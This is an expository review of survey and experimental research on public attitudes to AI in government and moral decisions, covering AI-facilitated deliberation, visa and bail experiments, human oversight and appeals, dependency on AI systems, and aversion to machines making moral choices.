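The average penalty was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but it varied greatly with people's attitudes to AI. It grew by 0.13 points for each additional point in a person's rating of AI's risks. The penalty would therefore be about 0.56 for someone who rated the risks two points above average, and 0.04 for someone who rated them two points below. It was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, had used it more, or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

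Organisers of citizens' assemblies already struggle to attract people who are uninterested in politics. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that AI would add a new "deliberative divide" because it would put off people who distrust AI, a group that does not match the familiar divisions by education or social background. A well-educated voter who follows politics closely might stay at home because a machine would be summarising her comments. An AI-run discussion of AI regulation would tend to lose the people most worried about AI.

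People who take part in AI-facilitated discussions seem to like them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study, participants rated discussions with an AI facilitator as highly as those with a human one on several measures of quality. In another, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt unwanted pressure to adopt a particular view.

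Both sets of findings can be true. The satisfied participants had already agreed to join, so the studies of experience leave out anyone whom AI had deterred from joining. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that direct experience may also change people's minds. But they point out that most citizens will have no such experience when they are invited, and will decide based on a short description like the ones in the experiment.

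### Why polls and experiments seem to clash

Half of the Europeans in IE University's 2021 survey favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, yet participants in experiments give AI lower ratings. One explanation is that people answering polls compare AI with politicians in general, whom many dislike, while participants in experiments rate a specific process described to them. The studies support only part of this explanation.

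Putting the results on the same scale removes some of the conflict between them. Starke and Lünich's published averages imply that acceptance of the decision was about 2.7 out of 5 when AI decided alone and 3.1 when politicians did. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of those who read about AI deciding alone would have scored above the midpoint, compared with nearly half of those who read about politicians. Three months earlier, IE University had found that 31% of Germans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running the country. The samples and questions differ, so the close match is partly luck, but AI decisions can be less accepted on average than politicians' decisions and still be acceptable to a large minority.

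The evidence is mixed on whether people choose AI because they dislike politicians. Participants thought they had very little influence over the EU's politicians, but still thought they would have less over an AI. However, the text described politicians at their best, drafting, debating and adjusting a budget in an orderly way, whereas a poll respondent might compare AI with a minister caught lying. Dislike of politicians cannot be the only reason people choose AI, because most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose an algorithm even though no politician was involved.

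The experiment better supports another part of the explanation, that choosing a decision-maker differs from rating a decision. The same group preferred the algorithm in principle but then liked its decisions less. People choosing in advance can imagine an impartial machine, but after the decision they can object to an actual sum of money. Many polls measure only the preference in advance.

Describing a specific use of AI does not always make people less favourable to it. Lünich and colleagues cite a representative German survey in which only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions, but participants in their own study thought an AI-assisted process for siting wind turbines was as fair as a human one. In Norway, support rose as people learned the details.

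Polls do not always favour AI either. *AI in parliament* (2025) explains that the UK and Japanese surveys described in *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* included a question about AI or robots making decisions in place of politicians. People strongly opposed the idea, even though dislike of politicians ought to have made it more appealing.

Support depends more on how much power the AI would get than on whether the study is a poll or an experiment. Where people keep the final say, both methods tend to find that people tolerate AI involvement, although not on measures of input legitimacy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians three quarters. Support is usually lower where AI replaces people. The main exceptions are IE University's 2021 question and the Heartland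 Institute's poll of young Americans, which both used wording favourable to AI.

The wording of experiments also affects their results. In a UK experiment with 1,201 participants, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), trust in government rose when the text described gains in efficiency and fell when it described the risks. The EU text mentioned that the AI would finish its work "within a few hours", but not how it could go wrong.

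A direct test would present the same AI, with the same powers, to everyone in one sample and ask them all the same questions. A random half would compare the AI with "politicians", and the other half would compare it with a description of a parliamentary procedure. None of the experiments covered here did this.

### What rating a short text can show

Ratings from these experiments are useful for ranking arrangements. For instance, they are good evidence that Germans in 2019 preferred a budget that politicians had debated to one that two politicians had only signed.

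The same ratings are poor evidence of whether people would accept actual rule by AI. Accepting a government mostly means obeying laws and paying taxes when one would rather not, and participants in these experiments had no law to obey. A low rating doesn't mean they would resist. Starke and Lünich's participants rated the EU's politicians 1.90 out of 5 for letting people like them have influence, yet Germans still live under EU law. They have practical reasons to do so, and they can vote for parties that want to change it. An AI government with a poor rating might also survive through habit and the difficulty of resisting.

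A good rating doesn't guarantee that people would accept AI government either. The participants judged one decision after a few minutes' reading. Under a real AI government, they would live with its decisions for years, and some would go against them. They would also find out who had built the system and whether anyone could correct it. Their opinions could improve if the system performed well, or fall sharply after one scandal.

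People's stated willingness to take part is a poor predictor of whether they will, even for a much smaller commitment such as joining a discussion. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, 40% to 47% of Germans were willing to join an online discussion. Fewer than 1% of the people the Norwegian researchers selected took part in an actual day of deliberation. The countries and formats differ, and the Norwegian researchers may not have had room for many more participants, but most Norwegians who receive such invitations decline them.

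## Human oversight, appeal and the sense of losing control

When researchers specify who would check an AI system, how often it would be wrong and whether anyone could complain, they are usually studying decisions about individuals, such as visas, tax returns and bail. These decisions belong at the third degree of delegation, in which an official can overrule the AI.

### Visas and parking permits

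*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,143 members of a British opt-in panel in December 2019. Each participant compared five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas, then five pairs for issuing parking permits, and each time chose the one they preferred. Every system used an algorithm. The features that varied at random included how much of the decision the algorithm made, how often it was right, what each application cost and whether applicants could appeal.

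The visa results make it possible to compare two systems. In system A, officials make most of the decision, but the algorithm is less accurate, the process is expensive and applicants cannot appeal. In system B, the algorithm makes the whole decision, but it is accurate and cheap, and applicants can appeal.

| Feature | System A | System B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' share of the decision | 75% | None | −4 points |
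| Accuracy of the algorithm | 90% | 99% | +10 points |
| Cost per application | £100 | £10 | +8 points |
| Appeal | Not possible | Possible | +9 points |
| Total | | | +23 points |

Participants would choose system B over a randomly drawn rival about 23 percentage points more often than they would choose system A over such a rival. Adding up the figures assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features. That is roughly true here, because Horvath and colleagues found little evidence that human involvement changed the effect of the others.

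If the two systems had the same accuracy, cost and appeals, the one with officials would be only 4 points ahead. It would lose that lead if employing the officials raised the cost from £10 to £100, because the higher cost loses 8 points. A right of appeal that raised the cost by the same amount would gain roughly enough points to offset that loss.

Officials' involvement mattered even less in parking decisions. When the council had little discretion, giving officials 75% of the decision added 3 points. When permits depended on need and officials had wide discretion, a 75% share added only 1 point, which could be chance, while a 25% share added 4. Horvath and colleagues interpret this as a wish to limit the officials' role. People may worry that officials with wide discretion will favour some neighbours over others, but the gap between 4 points and 1 is too small to be strong evidence for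 any explanation.

The design may also have understated how much people value human involvement. Even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, the description had an administrator processing the application, so participants never had to imagine an office without people. It is hard to picture an official making "50% of the decision". The accuracy levels were easier to understand, and the lowest was very bad, since an algorithm that is right 80% of the time gets one visa decision in five wrong.

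The preference for appeals is easier to interpret. In all three tasks, the right to appeal counted for more than twice as much as the largest share for officials. If a person hears the appeal, it is a form of human oversight that applicants can start themselves. When an official is supposed to check every file, applicants cannot know whether anyone read theirs.

### How much say AI should have

In three studies of UK respondents, Haesevoets and colleagues, in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They also thought it better suited to decisions with little ideological content, which might include the timing of traffic lights but not abortion law.

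Respondents thought AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the human decision-makers did. They saw it as adding mainly output legitimacy, much like human experts. This fits Starke and Lünich's experiment, in which the hybrid budget scored clearly lower than the politicians' budget only on input legitimacy. People seem to regard AI somewhat like an economist at the finance ministry, who may improve the results but has no mandate from voters.

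The preference for human influence seems stronger here than in the permit experiment. One likely reason is that survey respondents could ask for more human influence without giving anything up, whereas participants in the conjoint experiment had to give up accuracy or money to get it. Many people may want humans involved but be unwilling to sacrifice much for it.

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked about four levels of human control in Switzerland. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents considered seven decisions, ranging from detecting fake news to releasing a prisoner. These are the average shares across all seven:

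| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Full automation was the least popular arrangement in both years, as it was for most tasks in IE University's 2024 survey. The share who wanted no AI at all rose by 7.5 points, the largest change. Even with human supervision, the share who would let AI decide fell by 3.9 points. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in the highest-stakes decisions, including whether to release a prisoner.

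Baumann and colleagues associate the shift with the boom in generative AI. They had no comparison group that was not exposed to the boom, so other events in those 17 months may also have contributed. But the results count against the idea that people will accept AI decisions once they have used a chatbot, since 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT by the second survey.

People also want some control over AI in their private lives. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about delegating everyday tasks, such as booking travel or managing money, to AI agents. Participants were often happy to let an agent do much of the work while keeping some involvement or the final say. Wanting human control over government AI therefore does not necessarily reflect distrust of government.

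### AI as an agent of the public

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer an explanation of why people object to AI even when it works well. They use principal-agent theory, which political scientists and economists apply to delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who usually knows more about it and whom the principal can't fully supervise. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, as is a parliament that leaves the details of a law to a ministry.

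When a government office uses AI, the AI system is the agent and the public is the ultimate principal. Principal-agent theory normally assumes that agents have interests of their own, such as doing less work for the same pay. AI systems need not have such interests, but their decisions can still differ from what the public wants because of biased training data or badly specified goals.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect three problems:

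- **Assessability:** Citizens, and often the officials themselves, cannot tell how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** As the office loses its human experts, it becomes less able to manage without the system or to replace it.
- **Contestability:** People who think a decision is wrong have no practical way to challenge it.

The more capable the agent is compared with the principal, the worse these problems become. This can lead to what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". For example, an office introduces AI to process tax returns, refunds arrive sooner, and the government lays off auditors to save money. Some years later the system makes a serious mistake, and nobody left in the office knows enough to find the cause.

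Dependence on an AI system can therefore make its authority harder to revoke, even if the law does not change. A parliament may keep the legal right to switch a system off long after the staff who could do its work have gone. AI authority could then drift from the fourth degree of delegation, where a parliament can take it back, towards the fifth, where nobody can, without anyone having voted for the change.

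### Testing the theory in Britain

To test these ideas, Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the UK from Prolific's opt-in panel, balanced by age, sex and political affiliation. They analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions in random order, one about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail. For each subject, they received one of five versions at random:

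1. **Human:** Officials or judges do the work, slowly and with some mistakes.
2. **Benefits:** AI does it faster, more consistently or more cheaply.
3. **Benefits and dependency:** AI brings the same benefits, but human expertise has withered and the office can hardly question the system.
4. **Benefits and contestability:** AI brings the same benefits, but people face long and difficult procedures to challenge a decision.
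5. **Benefits and assessability:** AI brings the same benefits, but the developer will not disclose how the system works.

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that citizens were losing control, both on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| Benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
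| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

When participants read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose by half a point, but their sense of losing control also rose, by about a third of a point. These reactions are compatible, since someone can be glad that her tax refund will arrive sooner and also feel that she has less control over the decision.

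Adding any of the three problems outweighed the benefits, lowering trust below its level in the human version and sharply increasing the sense of losing control. The share of participants above the midpoint of the loss-of-control scale was 45% in the human version and 82% in the dependency version. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI. The published totals imply that only about a fifth to a quarter wanted this across the other two versions.

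The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. The human version described welfare claims taking four to six weeks and judges suffering from fatigue and bias, while the benefits version mentioned no faults. Participants may have welcomed a better service, and might have reacted the same way if the government had hired more staff. Trust rose most for welfare (0.67 points), where the human version described delays that caused serious hardship.

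Some participants may also have judged the human version more harshly because they had already read about AI in another office. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports this effect in an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight countries.

Neither point explains why people felt less in control when AI brought only benefits. If anything, a better service should have made them feel more in control. The drop in their sense of control was modest, though, and for welfare alone it could just about be due to chance.

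The much larger effects of the three problems need more cautious interpretation because the descriptions were strongly worded. In the contestability version for tax, "an anonymous machine" made the most important decisions. Participants then rated whether "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives. Those who agreed may have been repeating what they had just read about an imaginary tax office.

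The three problems also had almost identical effects. People may care equally about understanding a system, being able to challenge it and being able to manage without it. Or they may have reacted to a general story of AI going wrong, without paying much attention to which problem it illustrated.

### What this means for polls

In the experiment, adding a paragraph about dependency to the benefits version lowered trust by 1.0 point and raised the sense of losing control by 0.9. A poll that mentions only the advantages of AI resembles the benefits version without that paragraph. IE University's 2021 question on parliamentary seats and the Heartland Institute's question on armies both described a good result but not whether anyone could take the power back.

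The experiment can't be used to correct those polls because its participants rated trust and control and said whether they wanted more or less AI in government, not whether they supported AI seats in a parliament or AI command of armies.

Some poll respondents probably worry about dependency without any prompting. In a pre-test with 301 other people, Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the government could still function without AI. Agreement that it could not was 1.57 points higher among people who read the dependency version than among those who read the human version. It was 0.81 points higher among people who read only about AI's benefits, so about half of the effect appeared without any mention of dependency. Spelling out the risk in a poll might therefore reduce support less than the experiment suggests, because some respondents would already have taken it into account.

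A question that described only the dangers would mislead in the other direction. A fairer question would state the expected benefit and the terms, for example that an AI would hold a tenth of the seats for four years and that parliament could remove it at any time by an ordinary vote.

### Whether the power can be taken back

No published experiment appears to vary revocability on its own. The dependency version comes closest, but it combines the difficulty of going back with other problems. In the tax description, for example, the office has also laid off staff and made systematic errors that nobody can explain. Participants might have reacted just as badly to a faulty system that the government could easily switch off.

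A rough comparison by subject suggests that irreversibility did not especially bother people. Only the tax and welfare descriptions of dependency presented a return to human work as nearly impossible, while the bail description was about judges who had stopped questioning the AI's risk scores. Yet the dependency version did not raise the sense of losing control more than the assessability version for either tax or welfare. Both raised it by 1.50 points for tax, and for welfare, dependency raised it by 1.20 and assessability by 1.34.

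The experiment is weak evidence that people don't care about irreversibility, because each estimate has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point and the difficulty of going back was only a small part of a long description. It also does not prove that the public insists on being able to take power back.

A conjoint experiment could answer the question fairly cheaply by randomly varying whether parliament can withdraw the power at any time, only after ten years, or never.

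The right to appeal mattered a great deal in the permit experiment, but it is not a substitute for this evidence. A successful appeal reverses one decision and leaves the system in place, so a citizen could win every appeal and still have no say in whether the AI should go on deciding.

Researchers have also mostly studied AI with limited powers. Biały and colleagues found that the studies of public attitudes they reviewed almost never covered artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things a human mind can). Respondents can reasonably assume that ministers remain in charge when a tax office uses AI, but not when an AI governs the country, and there is hardly any experimental evidence on attitudes to AI with that much power.

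It is also uncertain whether people would notice themselves becoming dependent on AI. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human or an algorithmic manager, then asked them weeks later about AI in public policy. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that this experience had little effect on their views, while factual information could shift them considerably. If government AI works the same way, daily use may not alert people to the risk. Public opinion might change only after a scandal, when the human experts have already left.

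### Oversight in name only

Critics often object that human oversight may reassure people without protecting them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI tool. One automates its treatment plans, while doctors at the other review the plans and can change them. Many patients would probably trust the second hospital more, but if its doctors approve whatever the tool proposes, patients get the same treatment at both.

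Human reviewers have good reasons to defer to a machine. They may have hundreds of cases to get through, the machine is usually right, and an official who overrules it may take the blame if she is wrong. The Tech Policy Press article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that policymakers may confuse "human presence with human judgment". It adds that outside advice changes how people evaluate their own decisions, so a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer is no longer a fully independent check.

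Even a reviewer who intervenes may achieve little. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. An official reviews them all and corrects 20 of the errors, but also overturns 18 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 98 wrong decisions, only two fewer than before the review.

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* reports interviews with 20 people who saw a prototype of an AI welfare service. They were generally positive about it, partly because humans were involved in the process. The study shows how easily people can be reassured before there is any evidence that supervision works, which means a government could win acceptance of a bad system by having an official sign each decision.

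Human overseers do not inevitably defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, found no evidence that people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. They also found that people were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group. This pattern did not appear among civil servants tested after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert.

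If alertness can improve a review, a government can encourage it by giving reviewers enough time, publishing how often they overrule the system, and inserting files with known errors to see whether anyone catches them. These measures would at least distinguish reviewers who check the system's decisions from those who approve them automatically.

In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk for official business while a researcher secretly played the part of the AI. In interviews, participants asked for meaningful rather than symbolic oversight and a way to appeal. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the arrangements tested, but a sample of 43 could detect only large differences.

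Reviewers who defer to a machine no more than to a human expert may still defer too much to both. Appeals help people who have the time and knowledge to use them, which many of those who depend most on a benefits office lack. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan studied 3,249 people in the US and the UK and found that welfare claimants were more reluctant than others to accept AI in benefit decisions. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be. Because most respondents to a national poll are not claimants, the poll can overstate how acceptable an AI benefits system is to the people whose income it would decide.

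## Aversion to machines making moral decisions

Reviewers and appeals protect people from an AI system's bad decisions, but some people object even to its good ones because they think a machine should not make moral choices at all. This is a form of algorithm aversion, a preference for a human decision-maker even where an algorithm does as well or better. Much of the research on moral choices builds on the nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018).

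### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

Bigman and Gray recruited American and Canadian adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid most of them 20 or 30 cents. In the first six studies, participants read about either a human or a machine making life-or-death decisions, with about 120 people in each group. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden from deciding. Bigman and Gray combined the three ratings into a score for how permissible participants found it to let the decision-maker decide.

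There were four scenarios:

- **Driving.** A human driver or a computer program makes the life-or-death decisions in a new model of car.
- **Parole.** A state committee or a supercomputer called CompNet decides which prisoners to release.
- **Surgery.** A car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents. Dr Jones or a system called HealthComp decides to operate.
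- **Drone strike.** Colonel Jones or CompNet fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

| Decision | Outcome described | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.6 |
| Parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.8 |
| Drone strike | It kills four children and misses the terrorist | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.2 |
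| Drone strike | Failure for half the participants, success for the rest | 3.53 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| Surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.6 |

I calculated the last column from the published averages by dividing each gap by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. In Starke and Lünich's experiment on the EU budget, the equivalent figures for AI alone were between about 0.2 and 0.5, so people seem to mind a machine deciding who lives much more than they mind it dividing up money.

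Good outcomes reduced participants' objection to the machine but did not remove it. In the fifth study, a successful strike killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders, while a failed strike killed four children. Success raised the average rating by 0.71 points, but having a human decide raised it by 1.63, more than twice as much. In the surgery scenario, a machine that cured the child was rated slightly lower (2.71) than a doctor whose patient died (2.81), although these figures come from separate experiments.

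However, one success does not prove that a decision-maker is reliable. A participant could be glad that the child recovered and still expect HealthComp to do worse than a doctor with the next hundred patients. The first six studies also did not compare moral decisions with ordinary ones, such as which route an ambulance should take. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might dislike machines making ordinary decisions too.

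### A mind that can think and feel

Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to a belief that moral decisions require a complete mind, one with both agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or compassion. Participants saw machines as having some agency but almost no experience. In the parole study, CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

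Bigman and Gray tested this explanation with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap between human and machine remains after accounting for differences in perceived mind. In the parole study, about 40% of the gap remained. In the surgery study and the first drone study, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. The importance of the two capacities, agency and experience, was inconsistent. Agency explained more of the gap in the parole study, experience explained more in the first drone study, and only agency had a clear effect when the surgery succeeded.

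This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bigman and Gray assigned the decision-maker at random but measured perceived mind rather than varying it. People who disliked the idea of the machine deciding may have rated its mind lower as a result. There is a hint of this in the fifth study, where participants rated both Colonel Jones and CompNet as having more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56). Participants also gave CompNet nearly the lowest possible score for experience (1.10), so being a machine and being seen as unable to feel overlapped almost completely, and their effects are hard to separate statistically.

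Bigman and Gray avoided both problems in a further experiment with 485 people by varying the mind of a human, Colonel Jones. They described him as having a high or low capacity to think, and a high or low capacity to feel. A high capacity to think raised his permissibility score from 2.71 to 3.27, and a high capacity to feel raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. Perceived mind therefore affects who people think should decide. But the two effects add up to about one point, and the gap between the colonel and CompNet in the fifth study was 1.63 points. The rest of the gap could exist because people think a machine has even less mind than an unfeeling colonel, or because they object to machines for reasons unrelated to mind.

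### Attempts to reduce the aversion

The last three studies used the surgery scenario to look for ways of making the machine more acceptable.

Of 100 participants, 64 wanted Dr Jones to decide with advice from a machine called HealthComp, 32 wanted Dr Jones to decide without that advice, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide. The majority view matches the preference for hybrid decision-making in surveys about government.

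Participants heard HealthComp speak either in a flat voice, saying it had no emotions, or in an expressive voice, saying it did. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. Ratings of how permissible it was for HealthComp to make moral decisions hardly changed (2.29 and 2.43), and the difference could be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that some people found an emotional machine eerie, which cancelled out the benefit. The test was also weak, because even the expressive version scored below 2 on capacity to feel.

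Later research suggests that whether warmth helps depends on the stakes. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people credited a warm chatbot with more moral emotion when little was at stake, but a competent-sounding one with more in severe dilemmas.

**Expertise.** When participants chose between a doctor and a machine that were both right 75% of the time, only 7% chose the machine. When the machine was right 95% of the time and the doctor's accuracy was unchanged, 72% chose the machine. This is the largest shift in any of the nine studies.

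The shift disappeared when separate groups each rated one decision-maker. They all read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, but raising a decision-maker's own success rate from 75% to 95% made no clear difference to its rating. The average machine rating was 2.49 and the average human rating was 2.94. That gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, the smallest in the series. (The paper prints an effect size about ten times what its own test statistic implies.)

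People may therefore need to see the human's failure rate next to the machine's before they give weight to expertise. Even that is not always enough. Nine in ten Europeans surveyed by IE University in 2025 chose a fallible human boss over a flawless AI one. Lower stakes may explain this choice, since a flawless boss mainly benefits the firm, while a surgeon's extra 20 points of success could save a child's life.

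### The expectation of cold calculation

The rival explanation is that people object to how they expect machines to decide. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that people expect an algorithm to pick a measurable goal and pursue it regardless of anything else, a strategy the paper calls maximisation. This works well for finding the fastest route, but many people dislike it in moral matters, where they also care about duties, rights and promises.

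In the first study, 707 people each considered one of seven decisions by a health insurer. For every decision, participants thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximise some outcome, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another 706 people then read that the insurer might use an algorithm for one of the seven decisions, and rated how likely they would be to switch to a competitor. The average rating was 1.81 out of 5 if the algorithm chose who received advertisements and 3.38 if it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People were more inclined to switch when they saw more moral weight in the decision (a correlation of 0.93 across the seven decisions).

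Two more studies, with about 600 participants in total, tested whether people were reacting to morality or only to high stakes. The choices ranged from which group should receive shop coupons to which group a helicopter should rescue from a flood, and participants read that the person and the algorithm were equally accurate. They preferred the human more strongly when they saw a choice as more moral, even after Dietvorst and Bartels allowed for how important the choice seemed. Bigman and Gray had not compared moral decisions with other kinds of decisions.

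*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on moral advice, rather than decisions, with 2,604 British participants. A utilitarian judges an action by the total good it does. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry. A utilitarian adviser would recommend smothering the baby to save the rest, while other advisers would say that killing is simply wrong.

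Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human who gave identical advice, and would blame someone more for following the AI. They also distrusted both kinds of adviser for recommending that somebody be killed directly for the greater good. Many expected AI to reason this way. When 377 people saw the answers of four unlabelled advisers, 48.5% picked the one who was always utilitarian as the most likely to be AI, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Average trust in AI was still above the midpoint of the scale, so the results don't show that people rejected its advice outright.

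The expectation is only partly accurate. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking two OpenAI models, 1,000 times each, whether to push a man to his death to save several others. GPT-4o never recommended it, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. Both models are now old, but they differed this much despite coming from the same company, so there may be no single way that AI reasons about morality.

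### Which results separate the two explanations

If people object to machines because machines lack a mind, they should object no matter how the machine reasons. If they object to making moral decisions by calculation, they should also dislike a human who decides that way and accept a machine that respects moral rules.

Dietvorst and Bartels tested the calculating human with 1,605 people. An insurer was replacing the employee who decided which medicines to cover, with either another employee or an algorithm. Some participants also read that the replacement would learn to maximise measurable outcomes. The figures show how likely participants were to switch insurers, from 1 to 5:

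| Replacement | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made the employee much less acceptable but hardly changed how acceptable the algorithm was, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to maximise. When both used the same method, the gap between them shrank from 0.81 to 0.42 points, so about half of the aversion disappeared.

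This result supports the calculation account, but the mind account can explain part of it, because an employee who has learned to consider only data probably seems less compassionate. Participants may also have suspected the insurer of maximising its profits, which would not apply in the same way to a public health service.

Myers and Everett found that when an AI and a human both followed moral rules and refused to kill, participants trusted the AI less. This gap was no smaller than the one between a utilitarian AI and a utilitarian human, which counts against the view that people distrust machines' moral judgment only because they see machines as calculating. A defender of that view could reply that one principled answer does not change what people expect of a machine. Myers and Everett did find that people who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it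 next time than people who agreed with a human's, as if the AI had been right by luck.

People do not always judge a machine harshly for basing a moral decision on calculation. Myers and Everett cite earlier research by Bertram Malle and colleagues, who found that people blamed an AI less than a human for sacrificing one person to save several.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and many people may not distinguish between them. In *That's just weird*, a 2025 interview study about driverless cars, some of the experts interviewed objected that a car has no "gut feeling, emotion or empathy", and one objected that its decisions would be purely logical. Someone who thinks this way believes that a machine calculates because it cannot feel. Researchers would have to vary both how much a machine seems to feel and how it reaches its decisions to measure the two effects separately, and none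 of these experiments did so.

### Chatbots as moral advisers

Bigman and Gray's participants had to imagine a machine that could reason about morality. People can now read moral reasoning written by machines, and they often like it.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults short moral judgments by GPT-4 and by university students, without naming the source. Participants rated GPT-4's judgments higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. University students are not a demanding comparison, however, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the ratings to GPT-4's writing style.

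*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of these dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but saw no clear difference in nuance.

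These studies measure how good advice seems to readers, who may be wrong about moral questions or impressed by fluent prose. They also don't measure the effect of knowing that the adviser is a machine. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested that effect with the same column. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, which makes style less likely to explain readers' preferences. In a pilot study, 187 people, including a small panel of academics and clergy, rated Appiah and GPT-4 as about equally useful. Participants who had to choose preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time.

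In the main experiment, 642 people each considered five dilemmas under one of three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share preferring the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources named | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the sources hidden | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that aversion falls considerably once people see how good the advice is. The fall from 72.6% to 53.2% may overstate this effect, because the first group said whether they would rather receive advice from a human expert or an AI, while the second said which of two pieces of advice was more useful. A reader could find the AI's letter more useful and still prefer to consult a person. The last two groups answered the same question, so the AI label itself reduced preference for the AI's advice by about 7 points.

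### Accepting the advice but refusing the power

A person can, without contradiction, rate a chatbot's moral advice highly and refuse to let it make decisions. People can judge advice by its arguments and ignore it if they find the arguments poor. Handing over decisions requires them to trust answers they have not seen, including answers to questions nobody has thought of. If they suspect that the AI's good advice was luck, they have a reason to keep reading it but make the decisions themselves.

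An adviser also does not need the qualities that people look for in a ruler. A good argument for telling a friend the truth is just as good if the adviser who makes it has never had a friend. But people may want whoever orders a drone strike to feel how serious it is, because someone who feels nothing might order the next one too easily. Greater intelligence would not settle this concern, since, as Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, an AI that becomes more intelligent does not necessarily become more moral.

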